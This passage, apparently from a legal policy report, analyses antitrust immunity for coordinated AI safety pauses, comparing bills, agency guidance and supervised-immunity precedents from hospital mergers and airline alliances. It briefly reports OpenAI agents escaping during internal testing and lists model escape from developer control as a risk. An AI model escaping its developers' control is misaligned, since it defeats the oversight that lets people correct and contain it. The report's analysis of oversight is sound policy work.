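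The bill also says that its protection for exchanging information does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts, but it does not repeat these limits for agreements on delay. Labs that wanted to cut off a customer they suspected of distillation could therefore argue that they were jointly limiting the "use" of AI, provided they had sent a notice first. A court might reject this argument.

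SA 6561 protects companies that exchange information or assistance to coordinate strategies for delaying AI, but it does not expressly protect an agreement to delay, which is a potentially serious weakness. Latta's amendment has the same wording. A plaintiff could argue that these texts let the labs discuss a pause but not carry one out. The labs would reply that the required notice must describe a "proposed coordinated delay", which would make little sense if the delay itself remained illegal. The separate bill settles the question by letting companies "coordinate or enter into agreements".

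None of this would likely help the defendants in *Buist*. The exemption for delays applies only if companies send notice beforehand, and the defendants could not have sent notice under a law that did not exist.

### Where the exemption stood in December 2026

The Congressional Record entry for SA 6561 ends with an order that the amendment "lie on the table". In the Senate, this order lets senators call the amendment up later and neither accepts nor rejects it. The Senate had not begun debating its defence bill by early November, so it cannot have added the amendment by a floor vote before then.

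Press reports from September suggest that the exemption may have entered the bill another way. Asianet Newsable relays a Bloomberg report, based on one person familiar with the matter, that the legislation had been added to an annual defence bill. Gold (2026) reported in Semafor (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*) that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year, before negotiations. The two reports could describe the same draft at different stages, but neither establishes that the exemption is in the final text.

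The final text of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act was still unsettled at the start of December. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* later reported that work on a negotiated version was under way. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues described a continuing campaign to add chip export limits to the final bill.

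The exemption was therefore still a proposal, and its place in the defence bill was unconfirmed. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain because of disputes over military spending and Iran. The defence bill and the separate exemption bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before the new Congress meets in January. The sponsors could reintroduce the exemption, but they would need support from the new Democratic majorities.

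### Felstead's changes to existing statutes

Felstead suggests two changes to the law, one for pauses and one for information. The first would amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which probably excludes pauses because they restrict output. The amended act would permit output restrictions that have a demonstrable link to reducing risk, under a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process", and only after specific triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or an unexpected dangerous ability.

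This would give labs less protection than the Schiff and Banks bill, because the research act offers rule-of-reason review and lower damages but not immunity. In the earlier hypothetical example, an unlawful 60-day pause would cost the labs $60 million instead of $180 million, before interest and legal costs.

The labs might still easily lose, because *Professional Engineers* prevents judges applying the rule of reason from accepting greater safety as a justification for less competition. To win, the labs would need Congress to make a lower risk of catastrophe count in their favour, or they would have to show that the pause benefited competition. In his outline, Felstead does not specify who would review a pause, whether the reviewer could veto it or how long it could last. If Congress gave an official the power to approve and change each pause, his proposal would come close to federal supervision,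 but the labs would face lower damages instead of receiving immunity.

Felstead's other proposed change would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act to AI risks, or create a similar exemption in a new law. It would protect the sharing of incident reports and technical findings, but not an agreement to pause. The Schiff and Banks bill already contains such an exemption, so Congress could adopt that part and leave out the part on delays. This would give labs clear protection for the cooperation that OpenAI says needs no waiver, without adding protection for limits on the pace of development.

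### New guidelines from the agencies

The Justice Department and the FTC could give labs some reassurance without waiting for Congress by issuing new guidelines on collaboration among competitors. In December 2024 they withdrew their previous guidelines, which dated from 2000. The agencies said these failed to address "rapidly changing technologies such as artificial intelligence", as quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which campaigns for less regulation. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. According to Felstead, Ferguson's vote suggests that the FTC may be willing to write new guidelines under his chairmanship.

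Restoring the old guidelines would not help the leading labs much. The main safety zone covered collaborations whose participants together had no more than 20 per cent of the market, and the largest labs would probably exceed that in any market for frontier models. A separate zone for research required at least three other independent research efforts that could compete. Neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se, so a pause would have been at risk even under the old rules.

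In 2026 the agencies asked the public how to replace the guidelines. A Just Security article lists several organisations that urged them to address AI security, including the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work on defence. Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, also asked for guidance, as did the Law Reform Institute, through which the article's proposal for legislation had been developed. These submissions are advocacy, and commenters are not a random sample of experts, but groups sceptical of regulation and groups worried about security asked for much the same thing.

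In April 2026 the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance by the autumn. The article recommends the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a model for sharing technical warnings, but cautions that the statement does not necessarily settle how the law treats coordination on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates.

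The agencies could draw this line more clearly in new guidelines, for example by saying that labs may exchange test results through security staff who do not plan releases. They could also explain how they would treat a short delay during a joint test. But subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue.

### Business review letters

To request a business review letter, companies describe a particular plan to the Justice Department in writing and supply the documents it asks for. The department can then say that it does not intend to challenge the plan, say that it might, or decline to answer. The procedure covers only proposed conduct, so labs could not start a pause and ask for a letter afterwards.

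A favourable letter states the department's intention on the day it is written. The department can still sue later, though according to its rules it has never prosecuted companies that fully disclosed their plans before receiving a letter. Since other plaintiffs could also sue, the letter would mainly help labs by making a federal case unlikely and giving a judge a careful account of why the department saw little danger.

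Just Security objects that reviews often take months, which is too slow when researchers discover an urgent threat. The delay depends partly on which requests the Justice Department prioritizes. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the department promised to answer requests about the emergency within seven days of receiving the necessary information. It could make the same promise for AI incidents. Labs could also ask in advance about a standing arrangement for joint tests, so they would not need a new letter for each model.

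Stanley Woodward, the head of the antitrust division, has offered to meet with labs. A meeting would be less useful to them than a business review, because encouragement from officials would give them nothing formal to rely on. But it would be a sensible first step for labs that want to test unreleased models together, since they could learn which details worried the department before submitting a written plan.

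The labs are less likely to get a favourable letter for a binding pause, because the department would have to say that it did not intend to challenge an agreement that courts may condemn without considering its purpose. A request would also require the labs to describe their agreement precisely, and the department normally publishes requests together with its answers. If it refused, future plaintiffs could use that description against the labs.

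### Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act

Neither of the most prominent AI safety bills appears to address antitrust law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic shared privately with members of Congress. Large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and admit outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent danger from one of the listed risks would have to report it within 72 hours.

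The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to block a model. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. If a judge blocked Alder's model, Alder would need no antitrust immunity to obey the order. But the order would not apply to Birch and Cedar unless the government also had a case against their models, so it could not replace a joint pause.

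The law firm's summary mentions no antitrust exemption. Anthropic has not said whether it wants one in the bill, but its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that ideas like those in Amodei's essay on pacing were too new for the draft. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a statement that Anthropic was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language. Anthropic had therefore not published legal text that would permit a coordinated pause, months after first suggesting one.

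The FRONTIER Act would impose similar duties on large developers, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lori Trahan's new version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Published accounts of the act do not mention an antitrust exemption either.

In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock compares the two bills and considers the FRONTIER Act stronger on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. These powers could let the government stop dangerous work unilaterally. They would not obviously give labs implied immunity for a voluntary pact, because the authority to shut down one company's model does not necessarily include the authority to approve an agreement among several.

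### Protection without supervision

The proposals that would change or clarify antitrust law differ mainly in how much protection they give and how little they require of officials.

| Proposal | Does it cover a pause? | Who reviews it, and can they veto it? | Who could no longer sue? | When does protection end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latta's House amendment | Yes for talks about a pause; probably for the pause itself | The Attorney General and the FTC receive notice, and an adverse finding by either removes immunity | Everyone with a federal or consistent state antitrust claim, if the labs prove their purpose | No end date |
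| Schiff and Banks bill | Yes | The antitrust division receives notice; the Attorney General can seek an injunction but has no veto | The same people, except that the Attorney General can still seek an injunction on limited grounds | No end date |
| Felstead's change to the research act | Yes, after a specific safety trigger | He leaves the reviewer and any veto open | Nobody, but private plaintiffs would recover only actual damages | After a limited time that he does not specify |
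| Felstead's information exemption | No | No approval, if it follows the cybersecurity act | Everyone with an antitrust claim over a covered exchange | He does not specify |
| New agency guidelines | Unlikely to approve one | The agencies would state general rules, not review each agreement | Nobody | When the agencies change or withdraw them |
| Business review letter | Possible, but a favourable answer is unlikely | The Justice Department reviews the plan and can say it might sue, but cannot forbid it | Nobody | When the department changes its position |

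No published proposal appears to make antitrust protection for AI labs depend on active government supervision. Companies reportedly requested a broad exemption in October that might have included such a condition, but they have not published its text. The idea of supervised immunity for AI labs therefore comes from existing law, particularly the state-action cases and section 708, rather than from a pending bill.

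Congress could add supervision to the Schiff and Banks bill fairly easily. For example, filing a notice could protect a pause from antitrust liability for 14 days. An official would then have to approve, shorten or reject the pause in writing, and any approval would expire after 60 days unless the official renewed it. Labs could still respond to an emergency on the day it happened, but they could not continue the pause for months without a public official's approval.

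The harder choice is which official should review the agreements. The antitrust division knows how agreements harm customers but has little experience judging whether a model could escape its developer's control. The Commerce Department might be better placed if Congress gave it the evaluators' reports proposed in Anthropic's draft, though it would need advice on competition. Labs might accept such a review if written approval meant they would not have to prove their motives in court years later.

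## What happened where supervised immunity was tried

Active supervision protects the public only if officials do it well and keep doing it. American states have given merged hospitals antitrust immunity in exchange for supervision since the 1990s, and the federal government has a similar arrangement with international airlines. Some states kept hospital prices under control for years, but the supervision usually ended before the monopoly did, and prices then rose.

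### How a hospital certificate works

A state can approve a hospital merger or collaboration by issuing a certificate of public advantage (COPA), which replaces antitrust enforcement with state supervision. COPAs rely on state-action immunity.

Hospitals that want to merge apply for a certificate from the state health department, which often consults the attorney general. They must show that the likely benefits outweigh the loss of competition. The department can attach conditions, such as limits on prices or profits, quality targets, and rules for contracts with insurers. It then monitors the merged hospital for as long as the certificate lasts.

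Hospitals need a certificate only for mergers that would probably violate antitrust law. In a staff paper, the FTC (2022) counted ten certificates, seven of which let the only two general hospitals in an area merge.

Hospitals argue that merging lets them remove duplicate services and spend the savings on better care, and that the state's conditions prevent abuse. Some also say they could not survive alone. The FTC's staff reply that the hospitals in the last four such mergers they investigated had enough money to stay independent, and that the agency rarely challenges a merger that is the only way to save a failing hospital. They urge states not to grant any certificates. The staff are not neutral, since each certificate limits the FTC's power to stop a merger, and the findings of the studies they cite are more mixed than their advice suggests.

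### Prices during and after supervision

The studies compare price changes at a merged hospital with those at similar hospitals elsewhere, to separate the merger's effect from general inflation in health care. If the merged hospital's prices rise by 45 per cent and its peers' by 20 per cent, researchers attribute the 25-percentage-point difference to the merger and how the state regulated it. The figures below cover inpatient care and come from the FTC's paper.

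| Hospital | Years studied | Price increase during supervision, relative to peers | Price increase after supervision ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission, North Carolina (first study) | 1996–2008 | At least 20% | Not studied |
| Mission, North Carolina (second study) | Until shortly before its sale in 2019 | 25% on average | At least 38% |
| Benefis, Montana | 1992–2013 | Close to zero | At least 20% |
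| Palmetto, South Carolina | 1992–2008 | None | Not studied |
| Southern Maine Medical Center | 2003–2018 | 8–13%, not statistically significant | Almost 50% |
| Maine Medical Center, which had the same owner but no price conditions | 2003–2018 | 38% | 62% |

Mission is the clearest failure. North Carolina passed its COPA law in 1993 and extended it to mergers in 1995, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund (2019). Asheville's only two general hospitals merged under the law in 1998. The state capped Mission's profit margin and costs but did not directly cap its prices.

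If only its margin is capped, a hospital can easily raise prices by spending more. With a 5 per cent cap, it can charge $100 for a treatment that costs it $95, and $200 if it spends $190. The cap on costs should have prevented this, but Mission's prices still rose faster than its peers'. An economist who evaluated the arrangement in 2011 described how hard it is to write rules that a hospital can't evade and that still suit the industry decades later.

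The legislature repealed the law in 2015 after Mission lobbied for repeal, and supervision ended the next year. The for-profit chain HCA bought Mission in 2019, although the state had approved the original arrangement partly to keep such chains out. The later price increase measured in the second study came before the sale, so HCA's ownership does not explain it.

Montana did better for a while. The only two general hospitals in Great Falls merged in 1996 to form Benefis, and the state capped its revenue. Benefis's prices stayed close to those in towns that still had two competing hospitals. In 2007, at Benefis's urging and over the attorney general's objections, the legislature voted to end the supervision. Prices rose after the change took effect in 2009. Benefis's chief executive says he did not see these increases, but he also doubts that COPAs do enough about rising health care costs.

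Maine shows what can happen when a state regulates only part of a company. When MaineHealth bought Southern Maine Medical Center in 2009, the state's certificate limited that hospital's profit margin but put no conditions on MaineHealth's main hospital, 20 miles away in Portland. Prices rose sharply in Portland instead. The certificate expired after six years, as the law required, and the smaller hospital's prices then rose too. Its quality also declined on most measures.

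Palmetto's results are harder to interpret because it still had competitors nearby. Either state supervision or competition may have kept Palmetto's prices down.

Garmon and Bhatt (2022), in *Certificates of Public Advantage and Hospital Mergers*, examined four of these arrangements and concluded that properly designed regulation can restrain prices even without competition. Hospitals evaded the regulation in two of the four cases. The FTC staff's heading that COPAs "do not prevent hospitals from exploiting market power" is more sweeping than the results for Benefis and the smaller Maine hospital justify, though the staff also quote the study's warning about long-run harm. The stronger objection to COPAs is that states have seldom kept them in place. All but one of those in the study expired or ended after the hospitals lobbied for repeal.

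A supervisor can also lose the capacity to supervise while the certificate is still in force. West Virginia approved a merger of two Huntington hospitals in 2016. Soon afterwards the legislature abolished the salaried board that had approved it, halved the agency's funding and cut the staff who had evaluated the merger. The agency remained responsible for supervising the hospitals.

These studies provide much more evidence about prices than about benefits to patients. They cannot show whether a hospital would have closed without the merger, or whether savings paid for care that patients would otherwise have lacked. The FTC's staff say they know of no proven benefits, but few researchers have measured benefits directly, so the staff's statement is weaker evidence than a study that measured benefits and found none.

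### Ballad Health's missed targets

Ballad Health is a more recent case, and its supervisors publish a great deal about it. Two rival hospital systems on the border of Tennessee and Virginia merged to form it in 2018. KFF Health News' *Ballad Health’s Hospital Monopoly Underperformed. Then Tennessee Lowered the Bar* calls it the country's largest state-sanctioned hospital monopoly. It runs 20 hospitals and is the only hospital option for most of the roughly 1.1 million people in its area. Lawmakers in both states approved the arrangement to prevent hospital closures.

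Tennessee limited Ballad's price increases and required it to spend at least $308 million over ten years on areas such as rural health, mental health and children's services. A monitor checks compliance, and the state's health department decides each year whether the merger still benefits the public. Virginia makes its own annual decision, and the Virginia Department of Health's *FY25 Annual Assessment* contains the seventh.

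KFF Health News found that Ballad had missed about three quarters of Tennessee's quality goals over four fiscal years. Yet Tennessee gave Ballad an A in every year that the state issued a grade. In its May 2024 report, the state awarded Ballad 93.6 points out of 100, including 15 just for reporting its data. According to Medical Xpress (2024), scoring those items on performance would have reduced the total to about 79.7, below the 85 that the state considered satisfactory.

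The Tennessee Department of Health (2025) responded by announcing that quality would count for 40 per cent of Ballad's score instead of 20, and that Ballad would need 60 points to pass. KFF Health News calculated that the share of the score depending directly on the quality of hospital care had risen from 5 to 32 per cent.

But the new terms also made a good result easier to achieve. Ballad previously needed 85 points for the state's highest finding, a "clear and convincing" public benefit. It now needs 70, and it can earn up to 20 of those by handing over data and records. Officials can add five points at their discretion, so 65 may be enough. The state also reset the baselines for quality and said it would not disclose them until 2027, a year before the ten-year agreement was due to end.

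Tennessee gave Ballad time to adjust by not calculating a score for the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. The Tennessee Department of Health's *Certificate Of Public Advantage Monitor Annual Report* (2026) found that Ballad complied with the price limits that year. Of 18 quality measures, ten were better than the baseline and seven were worse, and Ballad did not have to report the remaining one. Ballad improved on 18 of 28 measures of access to care and did worse on five.

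This is a better record than KFF Health News described, but the two counts cover different years and apparently different sets of measures. The year before, the Tennessee Department of Health had found that nine of 17 quality measures were better than in 2017. None of these counts compares Ballad with similar hospitals that did not merge, so they can't separate the merger's effect from the effects of the pandemic or general improvements in medicine.

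Officials were stricter about money. After the year ended, Ballad asked to count more of its spending towards its commitments. The state refused part of the request in January 2026, and the monitor disallowed about $918,000 of mental health spending. Ballad was still $4.1 million behind on that commitment, but the monitor recommended no penalty because the gap was shrinking. He also found that Ballad's capital investment averaged 77 per cent of depreciation from 2019 to 2024, compared with 103 per cent at large rural hospital systems from 2019 to 2023. Ballad invested much more in 2025.

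It is harder to tell how emergency care has changed. The Tennessee Department of Health's *Certificate of Public Advantage Department Annual Report* (2026) repeats a claim from Ballad's report that emergency waiting times improved on the baseline. But Ballad Health's *Priority Metrics Scorecard* (2025) shows the median time from arrival in the emergency department to transport to a hospital bed rising from a baseline of 223 minutes to later figures of 432 and about 408. The state may have used a different measure or one of the new baselines, but an outsider can't check without seeing those baselines.

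Ballad and Tennessee both defend the arrangement. Ballad Health says it has maintained and expanded access, delivered high-quality care and reduced costs. It provided $65.8 million in charity care in the 2025 fiscal year, above the required baseline of $45.5 million. KFF Health News, which Ballad accuses of unfair reporting, agrees that Ballad has largely kept its hospitals open. Keeping them open was the main purpose of the merger, and the price studies from other states do not measure whether hospitals stayed open. In April 2026 Tennessee again concluded that the merger benefits the public.

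### Tennessee's repeal

The legislature nevertheless decided in 2026 to end the arrangement. Under Public Chapter 904, which the Tennessee Department of Health's *2026 Legislative Wrap* (2026) summarises, Ballad's certificate expires on 30 June 2028, and the health department's supervision of quality and access ends with it. The price limits can continue under the attorney general until June 2033, but they end earlier if a new acute care hospital opens in the area.

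In a letter of 1 April, *Tennessee House Bill 2278/Senate Bill 2414* (2026), the FTC had warned legislators that ending supervision where no competitors remain is in many ways "the worst possible outcome for patients". The agency still generally wants states to repeal COPA laws. Opening a hospital in Tennessee normally requires a permit, and the applicant has to persuade the state that the area needs the hospital. The original terms of Ballad's certificate barred it from opposing applications for these permits, but the state later removed that condition. The Senate's bills would have ended the certificate two years before lifting the permit requirement.

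The House closed this gap with an amendment, printed in the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 2414* (2026), that exempts new acute care hospitals in Ballad's area from the permit requirement once the certificate expires. The Senate accepted it, according to SuperTalk 92.9's *Ballad Health COPA moves closer to being dissolved*. The Manchester Times' *House passes Ballad Health monopoly appeal, heeds some of the FTC’s advice* points out that acute care hospitals are often the least profitable health business, so competitors might not build any, and the region could get less regulation without more competition. If a competitor does arrive, the amendment's wording could let a single small hospital end the price limits for the whole region.

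The FTC began its own study of Ballad's prices, quality and wages in 2019 and had not finished it by April 2026. Legislators therefore voted before the most thorough evaluation was available.

### Airline alliances and their fares

International airline alliances resemble a pause more closely than hospital mergers do, because the partners remain separate companies. Federal law lets airlines ask the Department of Transportation to approve an agreement on international flights and exempt it from antitrust law. With immunity, two airlines can set fares and schedules together and share the revenue.

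The department must reject an airline agreement that would substantially reduce competition unless it meets a serious transportation need or provides important public benefits, which can include foreign policy goals. Even then, the department can approve the agreement only if no reasonable alternative would harm competition materially less. If the agreement would not substantially reduce competition, the department can approve it unless it is against the public interest, and can grant immunity if the public interest requires it.

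In practice, the department also expects an open-skies treaty, which lets airlines from both countries fly between them without government limits on routes or the number of flights. Northwest and KLM received the first immunity for a modern alliance in 1993, after the United States and the Netherlands signed such a treaty. The department can reopen an approval and has sometimes granted one for a fixed term.

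Economists broadly agree on why immunity could lower some fares and raise others. Suppose a passenger flies from Cleveland to New York on one airline and from there to Stuttgart on another. If each airline sets its own part of the fare, neither considers that raising its price also reduces the other's sales. If they set the fare together, they have a reason to charge less. But if both airlines fly nonstop between New York and Frankfurt, immunity lets them stop competing on that route.

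There is substantial evidence that immunity lowered connecting fares. The economist Jan Brueckner estimated in 2003 that it reduced fares by 13 to 21 per cent on international trips that combined two airlines. Two Justice Department economists, William Gillespie and Oliver Richard, later found that nonstop transatlantic fares were higher on routes with fewer independent competitors, and questioned whether airlines needed immunity to offer cheaper connections. In 2017, economists at the consulting firm Compass Lexecon disputed the harm, finding no significant increase in nonstop fares. The effect of immunity therefore depends on which passengers a study counts and on what the partners could have achieved without it.

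Delta and Aeromexico received immunity in 2016 for five years, on condition that they give up some take-off and landing slots at Mexico City and New York. They applied to renew it in 2022. In January 2024 the Department of Transportation proposed to refuse, mainly because the Mexican government had restricted slots at Mexico City's main airport and forced cargo airlines to leave, which made it harder for other airlines to compete there. Delta and Aeromexico objected that the department was punishing them for the Mexican government's decisions.

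The department issued a final order in September 2025 ending the immunity from 1 January 2026. Delta and Aeromexico challenged the order in the Eleventh Circuit, which suspended it in November while considering the case. The airlines therefore still had immunity nearly two years after the department first proposed to end it.

### From hospitals and airlines to AI labs

The most alarming hospital result, a monopoly that remains after state supervision ends, is less likely after a pause by AI labs. FTC staff doubted in 2017 that anyone could separate Ballad's hospitals once they had merged. But Alder, Birch and Cedar, the invented labs that paused together, would still have their own staff, computers and models when a 60-day order expired, so they could start competing again at once.

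The labs' incentives would also differ from a hospital's. Mission and Benefis gained from repeal because they kept the merged company and were freed from the restrictions. If a legislature abolished the office that supervised a pause, the labs would lose their immunity for continuing it. They would have a reason to keep the office, although they would still prefer a lenient one.

A short pause can still have lasting effects. A smaller competitor might run out of money while it waits, and a lab that was behind might catch up. The labs could also remember what they learned about one another's plans. A pause that the office kept renewing would come to resemble a merger of the labs' development schedules.

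Tennessee kept approving Ballad despite years of missed quality goals. Officials there had no easy alternative, since breaking up the system could have endangered the hospitals they wanted to save. An official supervising AI labs could end a pause much more easily, but might be reluctant to. If a model caused a disaster the next month, everyone would know who had let training resume, whereas few customers would notice a product that arrived two months late. A rule that every pause expires unless the labs present new evidence would help counter this bias. The airline case is another reason for automatic expiry, because a supervisor that has to revoke immunity may spend longer in court than any reasonable pause would last.

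Measuring the benefit would be much harder for an AI office than for a hospital regulator. Insurers pay identifiable prices for hospital care, and hospitals across the country report standard measures of infections and readmissions. Even with those measures available, Mission evaded limits on its finances, and Tennessee awarded points for sending in data about poor performance. An AI office could check computing logs to confirm that the labs had stopped training, but this would show only that they had kept their agreement. To find out whether the pause had made anyone safer, the office would have to test whether the labs had fixed the fault that justified it, and even a successful repair would not prove that all three labs had needed to stop.

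Researchers would also have trouble evaluating the policy afterwards. The hospital studies work because most hospitals did not merge under a COPA and can serve as a comparison. If every leading American lab paused, only smaller or foreign developers would be left for comparison, and those differ in too many other ways. A year without a disaster would be little evidence that the pause had worked, since there might have been none anyway.

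The office could monitor prices more easily, and it should check more than the price of the best-known product. MaineHealth raised prices at the hospital that the state left unregulated. Labs that promised not to raise consumer subscription prices during a pause could similarly charge businesses more.

Supervisors' limited expertise is a problem in both industries, but probably a greater one in AI. State health departments had long experience with hospitals and still found it difficult to regulate a monopoly. A new AI office would have no such experience, and it would compete with the labs for staff. West Virginia's experience suggests that the office also should not depend on yearly appropriations. Tennessee's new law makes Ballad pay for the attorney general to supervise its prices after 2028, much as New York will charge large developers for its AI office.

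## Whether immunity can buy government oversight of AI labs

A legislature could offer AI labs antitrust immunity for safety agreements if they let officials inspect their work and overrule their decisions. OpenAI proposed a similar exchange in March 2025, in which companies that voluntarily let the federal AI Safety Institute review their models would receive "liability protections including preemption from state based regulations" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Both arrangements would give labs legal protection in return for access the government had not required, but OpenAI mainly wanted relief from state AI laws, whereas antitrust immunity would protect agreements between labs.

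### Why the trade is attractive

A lab could not keep the immunity if it dropped the oversight, so this oversight is much harder to abandon than voluntary measures. In November 2026 Anthropic announced several voluntary measures, including a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments. But suppose Alder, one of the three invented labs that agreed to pause under the immunity, stopped giving officials its computing logs. The officials could no longer review the pause properly, and all three labs might lose their immunity, so Birch and Cedar would have a strong reason to make Alder cooperate.

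The burden of proof would also encourage labs to cooperate with oversight. Labs that claim immunity have to prove that officials really examined their agreement, so a careless inspector, who would usually benefit a company, could cost them treble damages. They would still want the inspector to approve the agreement.

Supervision could also teach officials how to regulate AI. According to Felstead, Anthropic has acknowledged that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy. It also said that the terms of a credible pause must specify who adjudicates. An office that reviewed several pauses would get practice at making such decisions and could use that experience to write better general rules.

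The government already sees some models before the public does. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, has evaluated frontier models more than 40 times, often before release, according to aicentral. In June 2026, President Trump asked developers to submit new models for voluntary review. These reviews mostly cover models that are nearly ready for release. An official supervising a pause could also learn how labs train models and use them internally. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July did so during internal testing.

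### What officials would need to see

Nobody can reliably check from outside a data centre whether a lab has paused training, so officials would need records from inside each lab. The New Indian Express compares the problem to the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground explosions because other countries could not detect them from a distance.

| Question | Evidence | Who has it | Weakness |
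|---|---|---|---|
| Has training stopped? | Computing logs | The lab, and any cloud company that rents it computers | A lab could split one large training run into several smaller ones |
| Is the danger real, and has the lab fixed it? | Raw test results and access to the model | The lab and its evaluators | The lab could choose tests that suit its case |
| Is the lab still using the model internally? | Internal deployment logs | The lab | A log may show that the model ran but not why |
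| Did the labs agree on anything else? | Messages and interviews with staff | The lab and its employees | Employees may fear for their jobs |

Cloud companies could help check the labs' own computing logs, but some have a financial interest in the labs. Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to aicentral, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic.

One of Anthropic's experiments shows why officials would need more than computing logs. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), for 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. It may use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. The two kinds of research can look identical in a computing log, so an official would have to read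 some of the model's assignments and ask the researchers what they were for.

Anthropic has also started to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. This might make supervision easier, because fewer people could use a paused model and the lab could keep a record of each of them. But officials would need permission to access those clusters.

Outside evaluators already do some of this oversight. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express, says evaluators working inside a lab can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether it follows the practices it claims to. But according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the labs have not given evaluators the promised full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. The blogger also thinks any lab could game a written risk report, and complains that Anthropic wrote one safety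 framework to comply with California law and keeps another as its real policy. An official who could question staff under oath would be harder to mislead than one who only received reports.

The supervising office, not the other labs, should hold this information, or the supervision would weaken competition. Birch needs to know only that Alder's model failed, which safeguards it needs, and when the pause begins and ends. The office would also become a target for spies, so it should inspect the most sensitive material at the lab instead of copying it. Even then, a lab might hesitate to create records that a customer's lawyer could demand in court.

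### When a lab would accept supervision

A lab would compare the cost of supervision with the legal risk that immunity removes. Suppose a 60-day pause is worth $100 million to a lab called Alder, which would owe the whole $180 million judgment if the labs lost an antitrust suit. These figures are invented and leave out legal fees and criminal penalties.

Alder puts its chance of losing without immunity at 40 per cent, so its expected loss is $72 million. Supervised immunity reduces the chance to 5 per cent, and the expected loss to $9 million. Some risk remains because a court might still find the supervision inadequate. Alder should accept supervision if it costs less than $63 million, including the value of any secrets that might leak.

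Immunity is worth far less to labs for modest forms of cooperation. If an exchange of incident reports carries a 1 per cent chance of a $30 million judgment, immunity is worth at most $300,000, and no lab would let officials search its internal messages for that amount. Immunity for joint tests is also worth little, since labs can already limit their damages by notifying the government of a research venture. The legal risk is much greater if labs promise to pause together, limit the computing power they use in training, or withhold models that fail a common test. Immunity could therefore buy substantial oversight only of agreements that restrict what the labs develop or sell.

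One kind of safety agreement between labs would itself give the government more access. Labs could jointly give officials 90 days with a new model instead of 30, as in Just Security's example, or let them examine it at an earlier stage of development. If a state or Congress granted immunity for the joint delay in release, the access the labs offered in return would be the same access the agreement was meant to provide.

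How much oversight a lab will accept in exchange for immunity also depends on how its lawyers read the law. OpenAI says it needs no waiver for its current safety talks, and several present and former enforcers think existing law leaves enough room for legitimate cooperation. A lab that believes them will not accept much oversight to get immunity. If the judge in *Buist* lets the subscribers' case proceed, labs may become willing to accept more. If the judge dismisses it because the companies never reached an agreement, lawyers will have learned little about the legal risk of an actual pause.

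Congress could also undercut the trade of immunity for oversight by offering labs protection on easier terms. Under the Schiff and Banks bill, labs could pause after sending the Justice Department a notice. If that reduced Alder's chance of losing to 10 per cent, its expected loss would be $18 million. Supervised immunity would save it only another $9 million, so Congress would already have given away most of what it could offer in exchange for oversight.

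Offering immunity in exchange for oversight would not let the government supervise anything a lab does alone. Anthropic needed no immunity to delay its next model, so it would not have had to accept oversight in return. More importantly, supervision of joint pauses would not have covered the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped, because OpenAI ran that test without an agreement with a competitor. A lab that wanted to avoid inspection could refuse to coordinate.

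### If one lab stays out

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar pause while a fourth lab, Elm, keeps training. Elm can win their customers and catch up technically, and it has no supervision to pay for. If Elm is also less careful, the pause could increase risk. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe" (quoted in Felstead).

This is a realistic problem. According to Just Security, neither SpaceXAI nor any startup belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Meta does belong, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded to the call for a slowdown without endorsing it. He argued, Clubic reports, that labs already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because customers will not buy a dangerous product. That argument is more convincing for a chatbot that gives bad advice than for a model that attacks somebody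 else's computers.

Foreign developers and open-weight models, which anyone can download, add to the difficulty. Just Security cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that in mid-2026 open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. If open-weight developers kept up their pace, a two-month pause by every closed lab would use up 29 to 50 per cent of that lead. Losing that much might be acceptable if the labs used the time to fix a serious fault, but they could not pause often.

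A state could require that the pause begin only once labs with, say, 80 per cent of frontier computing power had joined. That would keep Alder from having to pause almost alone, but it would let one large lab block the pause or demand favourable terms. The three labs could not solve this by refusing to deal with Elm until it joined, since that might be an illegal boycott. The state also could not safely enforce their private terms against Elm without making its own decision about those terms.

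### A duty that needs no consent

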